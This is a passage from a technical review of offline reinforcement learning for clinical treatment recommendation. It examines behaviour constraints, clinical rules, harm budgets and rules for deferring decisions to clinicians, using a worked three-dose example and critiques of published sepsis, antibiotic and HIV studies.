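| above 0.10, up to 0.30 | low, medium | medium | 0.820 |
| above 0.30, up to 0.60 | low | low | 0.800 |

With real patients nobody can see the last column, so the designer has to choose τ from estimates or by judgement.

The threshold also doesn't reliably show how much data supports an estimate. If 10% of patients in this state received the high dose, a threshold of 0.15 excludes it whether the records hold 100 such patients or 10,000. In the first case, only ten people received the dose, too few to estimate survival reliably. In the second, a thousand did, enough to measure survival to within about three percentage points. Excluding rare treatments also cannot correct a wrong estimate for a common one. If doctors tend to give the medium dose to sicker patients,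 its estimate may be too low however often they give it.

### Penalties and imitation terms

A softer method keeps every treatment available but lowers the estimated value of those that clinicians seldom give. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, applied the best-known version, conservative Q-learning, to records of sepsis and type 2 diabetes. Its training objective adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

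$$\alpha\Bigl(\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\sum_a \pi_{\text{clinician}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,(\text{prediction error})^2$$

Here μ is a policy that tends to favour treatments with high estimates, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the sum pushes values down where μ chooses a treatment more often than clinicians do, and up where it chooses the treatment less often. For a single decision with μ held fixed, the penalised value works out as

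$$Q_{\text{new}}(a)=Q_{\text{old}}(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a)}-1\right)$$

If μ is the learned policy from the three-dose example, setting α to 0.02 changes the estimates for the low, medium and high doses from 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90 to 0.817, 0.827 and 0.780, so the medium dose now has the highest estimate. When α is below about 0.013, the high dose still has the highest estimate. When α is above 0.04, the penalty leads the policy to recommend the low dose, which clinicians choose most often.

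Nambiar and colleagues saw the second fault as a practical problem. Clinicians may often give a worse treatment because of patients' preferences, lack of time or limited experience, and a strong penalty then keeps the policy close to that choice. The team resampled the records so that rare treatments appear more often in training. They report better estimated outcomes in both diseases than with the penalty alone.

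Resampling adds no patients, however. Suppose the designer resamples the three-dose records until each dose makes up a third of them. With α = 0.02, the penalised estimates become 0.814, 0.828 and 0.878, so the policy returns to the high dose. The evidence for that dose is still only ten patients, nine of whom survived. Resampling helps when the rare treatment is good and does harm when it only looks good, and the method cannot distinguish these cases.

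An imitation term works on the policy instead of the value estimates. Wang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation*, trained their system, SRL-RNN, to maximise

$$J=(1-\varepsilon)\,J_{\text{outcome}}-\varepsilon\,J_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The first term is the expected long-term reward, and the second measures how far the recommended drugs differ from those the doctors prescribed. With ε = 0 the system learns only from the reward, and with ε = 1 it only copies the doctors. Wang and colleagues used 22,865 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, with one decision a day about which of 1,000 drugs to give. They measured agreement as the number of drugs on both the system's and the doctor's lists, divided by the number on at least one of them.

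| System | Estimated mortality | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.1% | 0.376 |
| Reinforcement learning only (a deep Q-network) | 21.2% | 0.064 |
| SRL-RNN | 15.7% | 0.409 |

The agreement figures are good evidence for the imitation term, because without one the deep Q-network prescribed drugs that had almost nothing in common with the doctors' choices. The mortality figures are less reliable, because Wang and colleagues read them off a curve relating estimated value to deaths, as Wu and colleagues later did for WD3QNE. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles explored a similar term for sepsis to make deep Q-networks more robust and bring them closer to clinicians' decisions.

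Wang and colleagues got their best results with ε at 0.5 and 0.6, but these values don't carry over to other systems, because the effect of ε depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a policy assigns a probability to each of the three doses and is trained with ε = 0.5 and the model's mistaken estimates. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the best policy under this objective gives the high dose 11% of the time, almost exactly as often as clinicians do. If survival counts as 100, with the same patients and formula, it gives the high dose 90% of the time. True survival is 0.799 under the first policy and 0.747 under the second, so neither beats the clinicians.

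The term also copies all doctors' decisions equally, whether the patient lived or died.

### Departing only where the gain looks reliable

Safe policy improvement puts the burden of proof on the learned policy. The system follows the clinician policy unless the records show, with a stated confidence, that another treatment is better:

$$\text{depart to } a \text{ only if } \; L(s,a) > V_{\text{clinician}}(s)$$

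where L is a lower confidence bound on the value of the treatment. Expert-Supervised RL, a method from 2020, makes the decision in each state with a hypothesis test, and the user sets how strong the evidence must be.

In the three-dose example, nine of the ten patients on the high dose survived. The 95% lower bound on their survival is 0.61, far below the clinicians' 0.80, so the system rejects the high dose. It also rejects the medium dose, because with clinicians' usual mix of doses, the records would need about 5,100 patients in this one state before a difference of two percentage points between medium and low counted as reliable. A typical state in the AI Clinician had far fewer. The rule therefore protects patients from the bad dose but gives up the small gain that a well-chosen threshold would have found.

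A confidence bound accounts only for error due to chance. If doctors gave a dose mainly to patients who were going to recover anyway, more records would tighten the bound around a wrong estimate of the dose's effect.

Other designs restrict the search for better treatment to options that many clinicians already use. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) first fits a readable model of what clinicians do, then lets the new policy select only from the most common treatments in each patient state. He tried the approach on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, and argues that standardising frequent treatment patterns may reduce unwarranted differences between doctors. In the three-dose example, the policy selects the medium dose when it can choose between the two most common doses, and the low dose when it is limited to the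 most common one.

Zhang and colleagues limited when the learned policy could choose a treatment, as well as which treatments it could choose. In their study of low blood pressure, a treatment was allowed only if at least 20 closely similar patients had received it. The policy made a choice only where more than one treatment was allowed, and otherwise followed normal practice. This reduced 102,844 time points to the 19 groups of patients described earlier. The rule still allowed the doubtful advice to give no treatment for the most severe low pressure, because enough clinicians had withheld treatment from such patients.

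PROP-RL combines several of these limits. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed it on 36,570 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and describe it in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. The patients needed extra oxygen, and the daily decision was whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid. Training used batch constraints to avoid treatments clinicians were unlikely to choose, and a separate penalty to steer the policy away from poorly documented combinations of state and treatment, which a threshold based on percentages alone can miss.

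After training the policy, Lee and colleagues identified the states where the choice made little difference to the outcome, and left those decisions to clinicians. That covered 36 of the 60 states. In another 22, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did. It disagreed with the majority in only two, where it always recommended the diuretic and clinicians had given it about a third of the time.

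On 6,805 later hospital stays, estimated mortality was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under clinicians, though the 95% interval for the reduction runs from just below zero to 1.05 percentage points. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under clinicians, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.8 points for the reduction. Without the step that leaves some states to clinicians, Lee and colleagues found no policy with enough support in past records to evaluate.

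In the two disputed states, each choice had hundreds of recorded cases behind it, but that doesn't establish which choice was better. Patients in these states were older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may explain why doctors hesitated to give the diuretic. They also had high levels of a hormone that signals fluid overload, which favours giving it. If doctors withheld the drug from patients who looked frail in ways that weren't recorded, those patients would have died more often for other reasons, and the drug would look better than it is.

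### Clinical rules

Written rules don't depend on what the records happen to contain. A guideline rule can block a treatment in certain patients, for example more fluid when the lungs are already congested. A ceiling limits the dose, and a limit on abrupt changes keeps each dose within some distance Δ of the last one. Together they define the treatments the system may consider:

$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s)=\{a:\ a\le a_{\max}(s),\ \ |a-a_{\text{previous}}|\le\Delta,\ \ a \text{ breaks no guideline rule}\}$$

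In the three-dose example, a ceiling that excludes the high dose leads the policy to choose the medium dose, with a survival of 0.820, however badly the model overrates the high dose. But setting that ceiling requires knowing in advance that the high dose is harmful. In sepsis nobody may know that, so rules are most reliable for preventing gross errors. A ceiling also doesn't prevent underdosing. That requires a minimum dose, which is harder to justify for every patient.

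Limits on abrupt changes can delay treatment that a patient needs at once. Suppose a system with the AI Clinician's five vasopressor levels may move only one level per four-hour step. A patient who is on no vasopressor and suddenly goes into severe shock would not reach the top level until the fourth decision, twelve hours after the first. The limit would also not prevent a gradual increase to a harmful dose. Jia and colleagues treated abrupt vasopressor changes as a hazard, and other researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a safety penalty.

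It also matters whether the rules apply during training or only afterwards. A filter that checks recommendations only after training is easy to add and inspect, but the action values were learned as if every treatment would remain available later. A policy might withhold fluid now because its action values depend on giving a large vasopressor dose in four hours, which the filter would then block. When the filter rejects the highest-valued action, the estimate for the next one may be just as inflated.

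Nambiar and colleagues used a simple heuristic to apply strict safety rules at this late stage. They argue that conservative Q-learning keeps its advantage over an ordinary deep Q-network after the rules take effect. This is plausible because the second and third choices of conservative Q-learning should also be closer to normal practice.

### A budget for harm

Since a reward based only on survival ignores side effects, some designs measure harm separately. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care*, for example, keeps separate value estimates for the benefits and dangers of drugs that can damage the kidneys. A stricter design puts a budget on each harm, so that the policy must maximise the reward while keeping every expected total cost within its limit:

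$$\max_\pi V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_j}^{\pi}\le \text{budget}_j \ \text{ for every cost } j$$

Such a budget limits only the average risk across patients. Suppose that the low, medium and high doses in the three-dose example cause serious damage to the circulation in 2%, 4% and 15% of patients, and that the budget is 5%. Giving everyone the medium dose would keep the average risk at 4%, below the budget. Because the model wrongly rates the high dose best, the optimal policy under the constraint gives it to one patient in eleven and the medium dose to the rest. The average risk is then exactly 5%, but some patients face a 15% risk from a dose that lowers their chance of survival.

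Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combined budgets with a behaviour constraint. They trained their system, OGSRL, on 18,923 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. The reward at each step is one divided by the SOFA score. The budgets limit the time patients spend with blood oxygen saturation below 92% or urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

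A component called the guardian marks combinations of patient state and treatment that the records don't support, and a further budget limits how often the policy may reach them. Besides rare treatments, the guardian also marks patient conditions that the records hardly cover, even if each dose leading there was common.

Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within its budgets and comes close to the best policy the data can support. The proof assumes that the data follow smooth distributions, that the designer tightens each budget by the size of the estimation errors, and that the recorded state contains everything that determines what happens next. The last assumption fails whenever doctors act on something the record omits.

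The formulas promise less than the wording suggests. One error term is

$$\varepsilon_H=\frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where H is the number of steps for which the policy stays in supported territory and c_max is the largest cost in one step. With the AI Clinician's γ of 0.99 and a 72-hour stay of 18 steps, it comes to about 8,300 times c_max. A patient who suffered the largest cost at every step forever would accumulate only 100 times c_max, so at these settings the guarantee excludes nothing.

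The sample size also looks wrong. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the published formula requires only 13 records to map the supported region for 13 patient readings and two drug doses, whereas the usual inequality for this kind of estimate would require about 15,000. The experiments also use a simpler approximation of the guardian analysed in the proof.

The experiments are more informative than the proof, because they separate the guardian from the budgets on oxygen and urine output.

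| Policy | Mean total reward | Estimated mortality | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 73.5 | 6.3% | – |
| Neither limit | 7.4 | not available | almost none |
| Budgets only | 7.7 | not available | almost none |
| Guardian only | 112.3 | 2.3% | 0.57 |
| Guardian and budgets | 111.0 | 1.4% | 0.55 |

The guardian accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With budgets alone, patients under the policy spent less time with low oxygen or low urine output than the clinicians' patients did, but the policy's total reward was about a tenth of the clinicians'. The budgets covered only those two readings, and the policy did little to protect anything else. With both the budgets and the guardian, estimated mortality is 78% below the clinicians', which is about as hard to believe as the similar claim for WD3QNE.

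### Does closeness preserve clinicians' mistakes?

The main objection to behaviour constraints is that they preserve clinicians' bad habits along with good ones. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026), scheduled for the American Medical Informatics Association's November 2026 symposium, examines a particularly dangerous case. When a patient is dying, doctors and family may agree to stop life support and provide comfort care. The vasopressor dose then falls while lactate, a sign that the tissues lack oxygen, is very high. The records used in the study do not label that decision, so a program trained on them may learn to reduce treatment when lactate rises, which Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry.

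One study compared two systems trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learns only to reproduce clinicians' doses, and its input includes the earlier doses. HCT-RL is not given earlier doses and estimates long-term values. MedDT did better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4.

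Ren and Liao then changed individual readings in the test patients' records and watched how the recommended doses responded.

- They added random noise to creatinine, a kidney measurement that should have little direct bearing on these doses. MedDT's recommendations moved 2.8 times as much as HCT-RL's.
- They set lactate to 15 levels, from very low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. HCT-RL's treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in all. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels and partly recovered at the extreme.
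- They lowered blood pressure, first alone and then together with a faster heart rate and higher lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case, and MedDT responded almost identically in both. On a newer set of records, MIMIC-IV, MedDT gave less vasopressor to the sicker patients.

A system can therefore match clinicians closely, score well and still respond to severe illness in the wrong direction. This is strong evidence against treating agreement with clinicians as proof of safety.

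It is weaker evidence that comfort care is the cause. Ren and Liao had no labels identifying dying patients, so they could not check whether MedDT behaves differently once those patients are removed from the data. The lactate test measures fluid and vasopressor together, so it doesn't show directly that the vasopressor dose fell. It also combines extreme lactate with otherwise unchanged readings, which real patients rarely have, and any model's output may be erratic for such cases.

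The study also isn't evidence against behaviour constraints in general, since HCT-RL, the system that passed, was itself trained with an imitation term and the penalty from conservative Q-learning. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. One difference, the extra weight HCT-RL gives to treatments that clinicians rarely chose in a given state, could even backfire. The rationale for this weighting is that common choices may reflect convention, but where withdrawing treatment is the rare choice, it would increase the influence of withdrawal.

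A constrained policy can still improve on clinicians because it learns from outcomes, which a pure imitator does not. In the three-dose example, clinicians mostly give the low dose, but a policy limited to their two most common doses learns to give the better medium dose. Yan and colleagues argue that clinicians' individual decisions may be safe without adding up to the best long-term plan, so a policy can also improve on them by combining familiar steps differently. Both kinds of improvement require that some clinicians already do the right thing. If clinicians in the example had given the medium dose only 10% of the time, a threshold of 0.15 would have excluded it, and the policy would have repeated their mistake.

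Learning from outcomes also gives the least protection to the patients Ren and Liao are concerned about. When most patients die whatever doctors do, as with the most severe low blood pressure in Zhang and colleagues' study, a small error in the estimates can lead the policy to choose withdrawing treatment. A threshold that excludes rare treatments wouldn't help either, because withdrawal can be common among dying patients. In studies that Ren and Liao cite, between 0% and 84% of deaths in intensive care followed withdrawal.

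A more direct remedy is to exclude from the records patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, as the AI Clinician's designers did, but a filter can miss some withdrawals. A rule against lowering the vasopressor dose while blood pressure is below target would cover the withdrawals the filter misses. However, that rule would be wrong for a patient who has chosen comfort care, unless the system has a record of that choice.

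## When should the system leave the decision to the clinician?

A constrained policy recommends a treatment for every patient, but a system that can defer gives no recommendation when a clinician is likely to do better. Deferral leaves the decision to an actual doctor, whereas a gate between two computed policies can only fall back on an estimate of what doctors usually do. Deferral is the extreme case of recommending a set of treatments, where the set includes every option.

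A deferral rule, like a gate, can repeat the errors in the estimates it relies on. In the three-dose example, a rule that only compared the model's estimates would never defer, so the patient would receive the high dose.

### Antibiotics for urinary infections

For some decisions, the records do show what every treatment would have done. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) studied the choice of antibiotic for 13,682 women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections at two Boston hospitals. The doctor has to prescribe before the laboratory has grown the bacteria, which takes several days. The laboratory then tests the bacteria against all four antibiotics in the study, so researchers can check whether a drug the doctor didn't choose would have worked.

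Two of the drugs are first-line. The other two are second-line, which means that they act against more kinds of bacteria but that heavy use of them spreads resistance. The reward for giving antibiotic a combines both concerns:

$$r(a)=\omega\,Y(a)+(1-\omega)\,(1-C(a))$$

Y is 1 if the drug works against the patient's bacteria, and C is 1 if the drug is second-line. Boominathan and colleagues set ω to 0.92 in their deferral tests. The reward is then 1.00 for a first-line drug that works, 0.92 for a second-line drug that works, 0.08 for a first-line drug that fails, and 0 for a second-line drug that fails.

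They added deferral as a fifth option, with the reward

$$r(\text{defer})=r(a_{\text{doctor}})+\lambda$$

where λ is a small bonus. Suppose λ is 0.05. If the doctor would choose a first-line drug that works, deferring earns 1.05, more than any recommendation could. If the doctor would choose a second-line drug that works, deferring earns 0.97, and the system does better by recommending a first-line drug that also works. The system can't know in advance which drugs will work, so it learns the average reward among patients with similar records, x. It therefore aims to defer when

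$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(a_{\text{doctor}})\mid x\,]+\lambda>\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,r(a)\mid x\,]$$

so λ is the smallest expected improvement for which the system will intervene.

The doctor's side of this comparison is based on what doctors prescribed, so it can reflect knowledge missing from the record. Suppose half of the patients who look alike in the data need one drug and half need another, and doctors can tell them apart by talking to them. Doctors would then choose correctly every time, while recommending the same drug to all of these patients would be right half the time. The system would learn to defer to doctors even though its data don't include what they noticed.

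Boominathan and colleagues trained the system on infections from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,941 infections from 2014 to 2016. They compared its choices with the doctors' in patients for whom it made a recommendation.

| Share of patients deferred | Fewer ineffective prescriptions, where the system decided | Fewer second-line prescriptions, where the system decided |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
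| 85% | 3.1 percentage points | 29 percentage points |

The improvement per recommendation grew as the system made fewer recommendations, so it was picking out the patients it could help most. But the total benefit shrank, from about 1.1 ineffective prescriptions avoided per hundred patients overall at 45% deferral (0.55 × 2.0) to about 0.5 at 85%. Frequent deferral is meant to save doctors' attention. Boominathan and colleagues cite alert fatigue, in which doctors who receive too many computer alerts start to ignore them.

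These results are stronger than most in this field because the comparison used doctors' actual prescriptions and laboratory tests for every drug. They still depend on doctors accepting each recommendation and prescribing as before when the system defers. The method also doesn't transfer directly to sepsis, where nobody can test afterwards how a patient would have responded to a different dose.

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

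When treatment involves a series of decisions, deferring now can affect whether deferring later will help. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) addresses this with a method called Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD). The method is meant for a learned policy that works well on average across several hospitals but is then moved to a new one, where patients differ and regulation may prevent retraining. SLTD leaves the policy unchanged and uses local records to decide when to follow it.

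At each step, the system compares two plans. In one, the learned policy chooses the treatment now. In the other, the clinician chooses now. Both plans assume that the system will again choose between acting and deferring at every later step. SLTD defers in state s at time t if

$$P\bigl(V_{\text{act now}}(s,t)<V_{\text{defer now}}(s,t)-c\bigr)>\tau$$

where c is the cost of taking up a clinician's time, measured on the same scale as the outcome, and τ is a threshold on the probability. Joshi and colleagues suggest that people who know the risks should choose c, with a smaller value in critical care than in chronic illness.

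#### The sampled models

The probability expresses uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. SLTD samples many models of how patients move between states (200 in the main experiments), each reasonably consistent with the records, and calculates the share in which deferring is better. The sampled models differ more where data are sparser. SLTD estimates the response separately for each time step because the effect of a treatment may change, for example as a virus becomes resistant.

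Suppose that in each of ten sampled models, survival is 0.80 if the clinician decides now. If the learned policy decides now, survival in the ten models is 0.69, 0.71, 0.73, 0.74, 0.76, 0.76, 0.77, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.88. After subtracting c = 0.02, deferring is worth 0.78, which is higher than the policy's survival in seven of the ten models. The probability that deferring is better is therefore 0.7, so the system defers at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.8.

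At τ = 0.8, the system acts even though average survival across the models is 0.766, below the clinician's 0.80. A high threshold makes the system act unless there is strong evidence for the clinician's decision, whereas safe policy improvement departs from clinicians' practice only on good evidence. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the best values of τ for SLTD were 0.2 and 0.4, so the system deferred even when only a minority of models favoured the clinician. The rule also ignores the size of the differences, so three models that predict a disaster count the same as three that predict a slightly worse outcome.

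In the three-dose example, whether sampling prevents the harmful choice depends on τ and the data. Nine of the ten patients who received the high dose survived. If all survival rates were equally plausible beforehand, survival on the high dose would be below the clinicians' 0.80 in about 32% of the sampled models. With no deferral cost, the system would defer at τ = 0.2 but give the harmful dose at τ = 0.4. If 100 patients had received the dose and 74 had survived, survival on that dose would be below 0.80 in over 90% of the models, and the system would defer at either threshold.

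#### Why it defers early

SLTD computes its decisions backwards from the end of treatment. At the last step there are no later steps to account for, so it compares the learned policy and the clinician directly in every state. It then moves back one step and calculates the value of acting or deferring there, using the decisions it has already computed for the states that may follow. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

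The calculation favours deferral before a patient is visibly in trouble. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is acceptable but falling, and the learned policy would give no vasopressor. If the policy acts now and the clinician takes over in four hours, the patient has a 30% chance of being in shock by then. If the clinician takes over now, that chance is 10%. Clinicians save 60% of patients who are in shock at that point and 85% of those who are not. The probability of survival is therefore 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.775 if the policy acts now, and 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.825 if the clinician takes over now. The gain of 0.05 exceeds c = 0.02, so the system defers at once. It might not defer under a rule that counted only deaths in the next four hours.

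The same calculation can justify waiting. If clinicians also saved 85% of patients in shock, taking over now would bring no benefit, and waiting would avoid the penalty for intervening.

Joshi and colleagues tested early deferral on an invented disease with eight states, one of them harmful. The learned policy tended to move patients from three earlier states towards the harmful one. Their method, SLTD, deferred in those earlier states, while a version that considered only the immediate reward deferred once the patient reached the harmful state.

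#### Results

They ran four tests. Each score is the average total reward without the deferral cost, and scores from different tests aren't comparable.

| Test | Learned policy alone | Expert policy alone | SLTD | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented disease | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, first study | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% |
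| HIV, second study | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% |

SLTD scored higher than both the learned policy and the expert policy in every test. In the diabetes test, the gain over the learned policy is weak evidence for SLTD, because Joshi and colleagues built the test so that this policy would fail. They trained it on simulated patients whose response to insulin was constant, then used it on patients whose response gradually changed over the day. The comparison with the expert policy is more informative. In the first HIV study, those two scores are close, and the intervals of two standard errors around them overlap. Joshi and colleagues also reported SLTD's score at the best of 66 combinations of c and τ, whereas the expert policy had no such settings to choose from.

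No clinician took part in these tests. The diabetes "expert" was another learned policy, trained on the changing patients and given some random variation. In the HIV studies, the expert policies were drug courses taken from medical guidelines or from the researchers' clinical collaborators. SLTD has access to these policies when it decides whether to defer, and they always do what they are expected to do. A doctor who receives a difficult case may choose a different treatment from the one expected.

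The HIV outcomes also came from a model fitted to patient records, not from patients treated under SLTD. An error in that model could make a bad deferral look good, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

Comparisons with other deferral rules show that a poorly chosen rule can do worse than either policy alone. For the first HIV study, Joshi and colleagues adapted a rule that Madras and colleagues had designed for single decisions, and used it to switch between the same learned and expert policies. The adapted rule deferred 40% of decisions and scored 3.33, below both the expert's 14.12 and the learned policy's 5.84.

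The benefit of considering long-term rewards depends on the disease. In the diabetes simulator, the version of SLTD that considered only immediate rewards scored 36.82, almost the same as the full method, because insulin acts quickly. But in the first HIV study, the immediate-reward version scored 9.67. Using one fitted model instead of 200 sampled models made little difference in diabetes but reduced the HIV score to 9.31.

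When SLTD defers, it can also show the clinician where the uncertainty comes from. It divides the variance in the predicted outcome into variance between sampled models and variance within each model. For one simulated diabetes patient, differences between models accounted for about 1% of the variance, so more records would hardly have made that patient's course easier to predict.

### Disagreement among networks

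A simpler trigger needs no model of the clinician. The designer trains several networks on the same task, and the system asks for help when their estimates differ. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, used five Q-networks. For each treatment a, they divided the standard deviation σ of the five estimated action values by the size of their mean μ, then took the largest result:

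$$u(s)=\tanh\left(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a(s)}{|\mu_a(s)|+\epsilon}\right)$$

The tanh function keeps u below 1, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The system queries an expert when u exceeds 0.2, which happens when the standard deviation for some treatment is more than about 20% of the mean.

This formula has two weaknesses. A treatment the system would never recommend can trigger a query, because the formula takes the maximum over all treatments. The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the scale of action values. Estimates with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a ratio of 0.1 and no query. Subtracting 1.8 from every estimate leaves the recommendation and the disagreement unchanged, but the ratio rises to 1 and the system queries an expert. Qin and colleagues rescaled their rewards around the average in the training data, so zero has no particular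 clinical meaning.

On simulated patients, the system queried an expert at 13% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for four other algorithms under the same set-up. But every method scored 1.0 on the safety measure, the share of steps at which the recommended treatment passed fixed checks on vital signs and contraindications, so the experiment doesn't show that the queries made treatment safer. The system also holds uncertain cases until it has enough to select a varied batch for expert labelling. The labels may improve later training, but they come too late for a patient who needs a decision now.

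#### Errors that all the networks share

Networks trained on the same records can give similar estimates that are all wrong. In the three-dose example, suppose five networks estimate survival on the high dose at 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. Their standard deviation is about 4% of the mean, far below the level that triggers a query. But all five learned from the same ten patients, nine of whom survived by luck. Starting the networks from different random weights doesn't change that data, so their estimates may differ little.

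One remedy is to search for rival policies that fit the data nearly as well. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for single decisions between two treatments. Its algorithm finds the policy that scores best on half of the data, then collects every other policy whose score is too close to rule out. For each rival, it creates a version of the best-scoring policy that abstains wherever the two disagree. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among these versions.

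This approach would probably catch the error that the five networks missed in the choice between the low and high doses. The high dose looks better by 0.10, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.11, so a policy that gives the low dose remains a plausible alternative. The system abstains because the two policies recommend different doses.

Sawarni and colleagues set the value of abstaining at that of choosing a treatment by coin toss, plus a fixed bonus p for the help an expert would give. With that bonus, they prove that the shortfall against the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n patients, instead of the usual 1/√n. Doubling the data then cuts the shortfall by about half, rather than by less than a third. However, the designer has to choose p. In the example, clinicians choosing between these two doses in their usual proportions would beat a coin toss by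 about 0.02. If real clinicians beat a coin toss by less than p, the proof overstates how well the combined system does.

The proof also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If they don't, adding more patients can make a wrong estimate look certain, as with the confidence bounds in safe policy improvement. The system would then rule out the rivals and stop abstaining.

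*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) describes a test in which the researchers hid one relevant variable from the model and withheld a recommendation when the predicted range for the treatment's effect included zero. When the range reflected only the model's uncertainty, withholding recommendations for more patients reduced the error rate only moderately. The researchers concluded that the range also had to allow for the hidden variable and for patients with few comparable cases.

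Newer methods allow for hidden confounding in the deferral rule itself. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate lower and upper bounds on each treatment's outcome. The more these ranges overlap, the more likely the system is to defer. If survival could lie between 0.75 and 0.85 on the low dose and between 0.70 and 0.95 on the high dose, nobody can tell from the records which is better, and it makes sense to leave the decision to a clinician. The strength of hidden factors' influence on treatment can't be worked out from the records either, so someone has to assume a limit on it. If that limit is too low, the ranges will be too narrow and the system will defer too rarely. Li and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic and partly synthetic data, so the tests don't show how well it works with clinicians.

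*When to Act and When to Ask* treats a human expert as a partial safeguard against bias from factors missing from the record, because a doctor may be able to see them. The safeguard works only if the doctor does see those factors. When the doctor has the same information as the system, deferral protects the patient only if the doctor uses that information better.

### The costs of handing over

Boominathan and colleagues reward deferral with a bonus, whereas Joshi and colleagues' method, SLTD, penalizes it. They differ because they assume different default decision-makers. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics has to make the decision anyway, so deferring saves the attention that a recommendation would take up. SLTD assumes that the learned policy is directing treatment, so each deferral creates work for a clinician. If the system and the doctor are equally good, the bonus leaves the decision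 to the doctor, while SLTD's penalty leaves it to the system.

The extra work could be considerable. An intensive care unit with 20 patients and a decision for each every four hours makes 120 decisions a day. If SLTD deferred 40% of them, as it did in the diabetes simulator, clinicians would receive 48 cases a day, an average of two an hour. The cases would rarely be evenly spaced, because several patients may deteriorate on the same night.

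A fixed cost c doesn't account for this. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of language models that can pass questions to human experts, makes the cost depend on how busy the experts are. In medicine, that could protect doctors from overload but harm patients. In the ten-model example, raising c from 0.02 to 0.05 reduces the number of models that favour the clinician from seven to four, so at τ = 0.5 the system no longer defers. Two patients with the same risk could therefore be treated differently, with one handed over on a quiet night and the other left to the learned policy on a busy one. If c stays fixed, the system still defers, but the patient may wait for a doctor who is treating someone else.

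A handover can come too late to prevent harm, so Joshi and colleagues designed SLTD to defer early. However, their calculation assumes that the expert takes over at once. In the falling blood pressure example, deferring now raised survival from 0.775 to 0.825. If the doctor arrives only at the next four-hour step, that gain disappears because the learned policy has already made the decision.

SLTD also assumes that clinicians do as well after a handover as they did in the records, where they had usually been treating the patient already. A doctor who takes over after twelve hours of automated treatment has to work out why the doses changed, how the patient responded and what the system may have missed. In the blood pressure example, if this difficulty lowers the chance of survival under the doctor by more than 0.05, deferring does more harm than letting the learned policy act for one more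 step. Joshi and colleagues' experiments can't measure this loss because their expert is a computed policy, which a handover doesn't impair.

Repeated handovers would make the problem worse. A 72-hour stay has 18 four-hour steps. If the system defers six of them, control changes twice when they form one block in the middle of the stay and twelve times when they are scattered. SLTD applies the same total penalty in both cases because it counts deferred decisions, not changes of control. A designer could penalise each change instead, which would favour fewer and longer periods under the doctor, but the system would then have to track who made the previous decision.

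When the system only gives advice, the doctor has been making the decisions all along and is less likely to lose track of the patient's treatment. But the doctor must still be able to tell a deferral from a recommendation. In sepsis systems, giving neither fluid nor vasopressor is one of the 25 possible treatments, so a doctor could mistake a blank screen for advice to give neither.

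## What can the clinician choose or override, and what does that do to outcomes?

A system can list several treatments for the doctor to choose from, warn against certain treatments, or make one recommendation that the doctor can change. In all these designs, the patient's outcome depends on both how good the advice is and how the doctor uses it.

### Lists of nearly equal treatments

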